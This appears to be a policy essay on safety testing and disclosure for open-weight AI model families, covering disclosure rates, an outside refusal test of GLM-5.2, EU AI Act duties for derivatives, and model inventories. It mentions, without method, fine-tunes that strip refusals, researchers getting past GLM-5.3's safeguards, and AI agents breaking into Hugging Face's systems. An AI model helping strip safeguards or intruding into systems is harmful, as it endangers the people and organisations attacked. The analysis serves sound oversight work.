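The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. A developer that carefully tested one model in a release of ten would score 10%, and fully testing every model is rarely sensible. The count also goes back to 2021, so it may understate current practice. The 813 models without any disclosure are more worrying. The companies may have tested some of them privately, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to decide whether to test a derivative.

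Alibaba has published member-level results before. Its 2024 technical report on Qwen2 compared the 72B model with GPT-4 and a Mistral model on four kinds of harmful request. Alibaba later said it had removed attack data from Qwen4-Max's training, but that statement included no test result. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published detailed safety results that September, in the supplement to an article in *Nature*, after people had been building on the model for eight months.

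DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 would require testing before release, but not publication of the results. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers. An L1 model is weaker in a given area of risk than the strongest open-weight models, and DeepSeek can release it once it passes the applicable safety assessment. An L2 model matches or exceeds the strongest open models, and an L3 model matches or exceeds the best models of any kind. Both need approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people, mostly staff. For L3, the company must also state in an internal document that a safety margin remains. The upper limit of L1 rises whenever another developer publishes a stronger open model, so a capability that needed the committee's approval one month may not need it the next.

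American developers have published more about their open models, though in uneven detail. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives refusal and jailbreak results for both sizes and describes the worst-case training of the larger one. In its 2024 card for Llama 3.2, Meta argued that its hacking-risk tests of Llama 3.1 405B broadly applied to the new 1B and 3B models because these were less capable. That argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities but would not work for refusals. Google's 2025 card for Gemma 3 covered all sizes with one verbal summary, which reported major improvements over earlier Gemma models without giving rates. Google disclosed that it had used only English prompts, an important limit because Gemma 4's later improvement in English did not extend to African languages.

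SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure can't show how far ahead American companies are. A fair comparison would count every size and version of Llama and Gemma the same way.

### An outside test of GLM-5.2

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, because anyone can test published weights without the developer's permission. In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

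SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both subjects. The comparison with Claude on hacking ability is weak because of the refusals. The finding about refusals is clearer, although its precision depends on the number of tasks. By the rule of three, zero refusals in 20 tasks would still be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 15%.

Refusals can also block legitimate security work, because security staff ask for much the same help as attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A fuller report would give separate refusal rates for plainly malicious requests and for legitimate security work.

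The result also needed an expiry date, because readers can't assume that SaferAI's finding of no refusals holds even for the next release. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 within months, and the newer model evidently refused at least some requests, since Fasano and colleagues had to use simple techniques to get past its safeguards.

### When EU rules allow an old result to stand

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations only of models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that level as having systemic risk. Publishing the weights under an open licence exempts smaller models from some paperwork, but models with systemic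 risk get no exemption.

Many members of a family probably fall below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token. A dense 27B model trained on 36 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion = 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

a little over half the threshold. A model with 95 billion active parameters, as in the largest open Qwen model, would cross it at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

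These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before the duties began, such as the original Qwen3 models, have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Developers need not repeat parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". They must also run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of further training or when the model gains new tools. If the results warrant it, they must extend the assessment.

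A separate provision covers models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. Developers normally have to use independent evaluators, but they can skip this step for a similarly safe model, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They may also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety framework and model report. The provision mainly reduces outside scrutiny, and developers still have to assess the risk themselves.

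Whether two models count as similar depends partly on whether their benchmark scores are comparable, so the choice of benchmark matters. DeepSeek's R1-0528 update would have looked similar to the original R1 on general knowledge but not on hacking. For open-weight models, the developer should compare both models without their safeguards.

The EU counts all later development of the same large pretraining run by the original developer as the same model, whatever the version number, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Orrick. If Maier is right that Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base, the EU would treat them as one model, even though K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking. Under the code, Moonshot could not reuse K3's hacking assessment for K3.1 Pro, because it would no longer be appropriate, but other parts of K3's assessment might still be.

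### When a modifier becomes the provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider, with their own legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

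Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that level. O'Brien and colleagues used only about 0.06% of the original compute to retrain their filtered models on biological threats, and a third would be 600 times as much. Removing refusals can take even less, and merging or quantising a model involves almost no training.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a fixed figure. According to Freshfields, another law firm, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For the 27B model in the earlier example, the fixed figure would be about 58 times lower than a third of the actual compute. Some modifiers therefore face a stricter rule when developers don't disclose their training compute.

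Even above the threshold, the Commission limits the modifier's duties to the modification, mainly documenting the changes and the new training data. It chose a high threshold deliberately, so that most people could build on existing models without a heavy burden. That is a good reason not to make every hobbyist write a full risk assessment. But compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards, and the guidelines leave these cases largely uncovered:

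| Case | Does EU law normally require an evaluation? |
|---|---|
| New member above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, by its developer |
| Smaller member of the same release | No, unless the Commission designates it |
| Fine-tune that removes refusals | Not by the person who made it |
| Merge or quantised copy | No |

The guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so a court could still decide that a modification that used little compute had changed a model's risk enough to matter.

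### Who should do which tests

**The original developer** knows the training data, has the computing power, and can still change the model before anyone downloads it. But developers also profit from a favourable result. Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding who may use which models, and note that self-assessment by developers is fast but lacks independent verification. The same is true when developers run their own safety tests.

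**The derivative's maker** is often the only person who knows what changed, and a paired comparison with the parent model needs few resources. But requiring one would mainly affect conscientious makers, because someone who removes refusals on purpose can publish anonymously or not at all. Many makers are also volunteers, and a demanding requirement might lead them to stop documenting their models.

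**The deploying company** controls the system prompt, the tools and the data that the model can reach, and no upstream test can cover that combination. The company is also accountable to its customers and can block outgoing connections. But most companies can't test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and they may not know which model a supplier used, as with Cursor's Composer 2. If every company tested the same member of a model family from scratch, they would repeat much of the work.

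**The hosting platform** could reach many makers and users at once. At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, an hour of automated refusal testing for each would keep eight or nine machines busy around the clock, if each model fits on one machine. A large platform could afford that, but not full evaluations. But automatic graders make errors, and uploaders could train on a known test or move to another site. A platform would do more good by displaying file hashes, parent models and published evaluations, and by notifying the makers of derivatives when a parent fails.

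**Public institutes** can run sensitive tests and have no product to sell. The UK and US institutes' comparisons of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models are among the most useful evidence available. Toh and Jain prefer such independent bodies for setting access levels, because regulators' legal thresholds are authoritative but slow and coarse. However, an institute only has the capacity to examine a few members of each family.

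Public testing also reflects what each government worries about. China's CAICT, a state research institute, has run recurring safety tests since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2026, Chinese authorities were building another benchmark, covering concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The White House's voluntary review of hacking risk reportedly covers only certain closed models.

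A practical division gives the first test to whoever made the change:

| Event | Who tests first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New release | Developer | Most capable member fully, refusals at every size |
| New fine-tune, merge or quantised copy | Its maker | Paired comparison with the parent |
| New system prompt, tools or data | Deploying company | The product as customers will use it |
| Better tampering method or agent software | Public institute | The most capable members already in use |
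| Confirmed failure in a popular member | Developer | The same failure in other members |

If a derivative's maker has published no test, the company deploying it should run the paired comparison itself. When better tampering methods appear, an institute should retest the model, because the model has not changed and so no maker or company has an obvious reason to test it again. An institute may also have to step in when a developer does not respond to a reported failure.

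### Knowing which models are in use

None of this works if companies don't know which models they are running. The November 2026 report published by the House Homeland Security Committee groups its recommendations under five headings, including "Know What Is Running". The other four cover building American alternatives, sharing information about threats, penalising the illicit copying of American models' abilities, and setting lasting rules with allies.

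The committees argue for tracking models because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. They compare this with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison illustrates hidden dependence better than the difficulty of replacement, since DoorDash expected to be able to stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

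Defenders of open models object mainly to restrictions. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Toh and Jain oppose open release of the most capable models but still list substantial benefits of open weights, including private use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing.

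A company can keep an inventory without giving up any of these benefits. A 2024 US government review, which Toh and Jain cite, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* urges policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people use Chinese open models.

Tracking could still do harm if it recorded only a model's country of origin. Companies might then replace a well-tested Qwen model with an untested derivative of Llama and appear to have reduced their risk. A list of origins could also be used to decide which models to ban. A more useful inventory would cover every family and record each model's file hash, parent model and latest evaluation, along with the product that uses it. Suppliers would have to pass this information on to their customers. A company could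 then automatically compare its hashes with published reports and learn within hours that a model it uses had failed a test.
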